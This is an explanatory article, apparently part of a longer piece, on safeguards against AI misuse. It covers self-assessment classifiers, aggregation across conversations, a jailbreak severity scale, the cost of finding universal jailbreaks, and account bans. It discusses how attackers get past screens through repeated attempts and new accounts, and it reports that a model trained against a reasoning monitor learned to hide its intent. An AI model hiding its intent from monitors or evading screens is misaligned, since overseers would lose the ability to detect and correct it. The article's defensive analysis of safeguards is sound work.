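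On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is a much stricter limit than the benchmark's 10%, though the test conversations were different. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Whatever leads Claude to give an unsafe answer may also lead it to rate that answer as safe. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

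### Combining evidence across conversations

Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation can miss a task spread over several of them. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested three ways of judging a user's history on 336 scenarios:

| Method | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
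| Combine the capabilities gained in all conversations (Magnet) | 75.0% | About 95% |

Magnet starts with expert-written lists of the components that different attacks require. A language model records which components the AI's replies supplied in each conversation. The system then combines each user's records and flags anyone who has gathered a large enough share of the components for one attack. Mixing in harmless conversations doesn't change the combined record.

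Combining conversations produces a large gain, but the simpler method of judging 20 messages together achieved most of the same gain. Precision was measured on a roughly balanced test set and would be much lower in ordinary traffic. Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have listed, and it was tested on the assumption that each attacker kept to one account. If attackers can replace their accounts, the provider needs to link their conversations through something harder to change. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details or device identifiers, but did not test them.

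Long records of users' activity also create a privacy problem. A system like Magnet could keep only the list of components and delete the conversations, but a human auditor would then have little to check before closing an account.

### Grading a bypass by severity

A miss rate counts every unsafe output equally, although one may be of no practical use to an attacker and another may enable a serious attack. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this into account. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

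| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or is still secret | Already public |

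If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Suppose one jailbreak always works but finds only flaws that a free scanner would find, while another works once in 50 tries and gives expert help with many kinds of attack. The first has a miss rate of 100% but is rated CJS-0. The second has a miss rate of 2% but is far more dangerous, and an attacker needs only about 50 tries, on average, to get its help. Breadth also matters because many attacks have several steps, and a jailbreak that helps with only one step leaves the attacker to do the rest alone. Under the cost-ratio rule, the scale estimates how bad a particular miss is, while the miss rate measures only how often misses happen.

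The capability gain depends on the date as well as the output. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

This comparison is reasonable when it is with security scanners that defenders also use, but less so when it is with other AI models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak becomes less severe on this scale even though the public is no safer. The scale then measures the extra harm done by one company's failure, which helps that company decide what to fix first but is a poor guide to the total danger.

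A shared scale could still make disputes easier to settle. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help. With agreed scores, the two sides could at least argue about how much capability the jailbreak added or how broadly it worked, rather than what "jailbreak" means. The draft covers only cybersecurity so far, and its authors have an interest in how the public judges jailbreaks of their own models.

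### What attackers pay

Each attempt to get past a screen takes an attacker time and money, may produce a worse answer, and risks the loss of their account. Calculations about repeated attempts that leave out these limits can make every screen look useless, because anyone with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI used several hundred thousand automated prompts to estimate what an attacker with the same tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area tested, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated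 that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Safeguards can therefore raise the cost of an attack more than a hundredfold, enough to deter many casual users. But the estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An attacker can also try a less protected model, so a strong screen may shift some harm elsewhere instead of preventing it.

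Once an attacker finds a method that works, the cost per output falls with each use. A $14,000 search costs $14 per output if the attacker gets 1,000 outputs from it, and less if they share the method. The developer can limit reuse by fixing the weakness quickly. If people use a method 100 times a day, a fix after three days instead of 30 prevents 2,700 unsafe outputs. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start work on preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

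Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, but this is a less dependable deterrent. Two attacks on Anthropic's 2025 classifiers greatly reduced the model's accuracy on hard science questions. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei found that sophisticated jailbreaks of frontier models caused little loss, according to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*. Bans are also a weak deterrent if new accounts are easy to open. If an account is banned after three flags and attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 34 accounts on average to get one unsafe output past a screen with 99% sensitivity. Opening that many is a nuisance if each account requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity.

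### Harm that nobody intends

Many unsafe outputs come from ordinary conversations, such as when someone asks about a drug dose and the model gives a dangerous answer. The user doesn't want that answer and isn't trying to get it past the screen. If the screen misses one such answer in 100, nobody learns from the miss how to get another one through.

Stroke triage is a much closer comparison for accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, than for deliberate misuse. If the model and its users haven't changed much, sensitivity measured on a random sample of last month's bad medical advice is a reasonable guide to sensitivity this month. Developers should therefore measure sensitivity separately for accidental harm and deliberate misuse. A combined figure could look excellent because accidental cases are common, even if a small group of attackers gets through every time.

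Accidental harm can still build up over several conversations. Isak and Dressman suggest adapting their method to look for a delusional belief or a crisis that worsens over weeks, although they haven't tested this. The system would then combine a user's conversations to offer help early, so a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary offer of support instead of a closed account.

Training can also make a model's outputs harder to screen, even when users aren't trying to avoid detection. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intent. If developers reward a model for outputs that pass the screen, they may teach it to make mistakes that the screen can't detect. Keeping at least one test out of training would help them notice if this happens.
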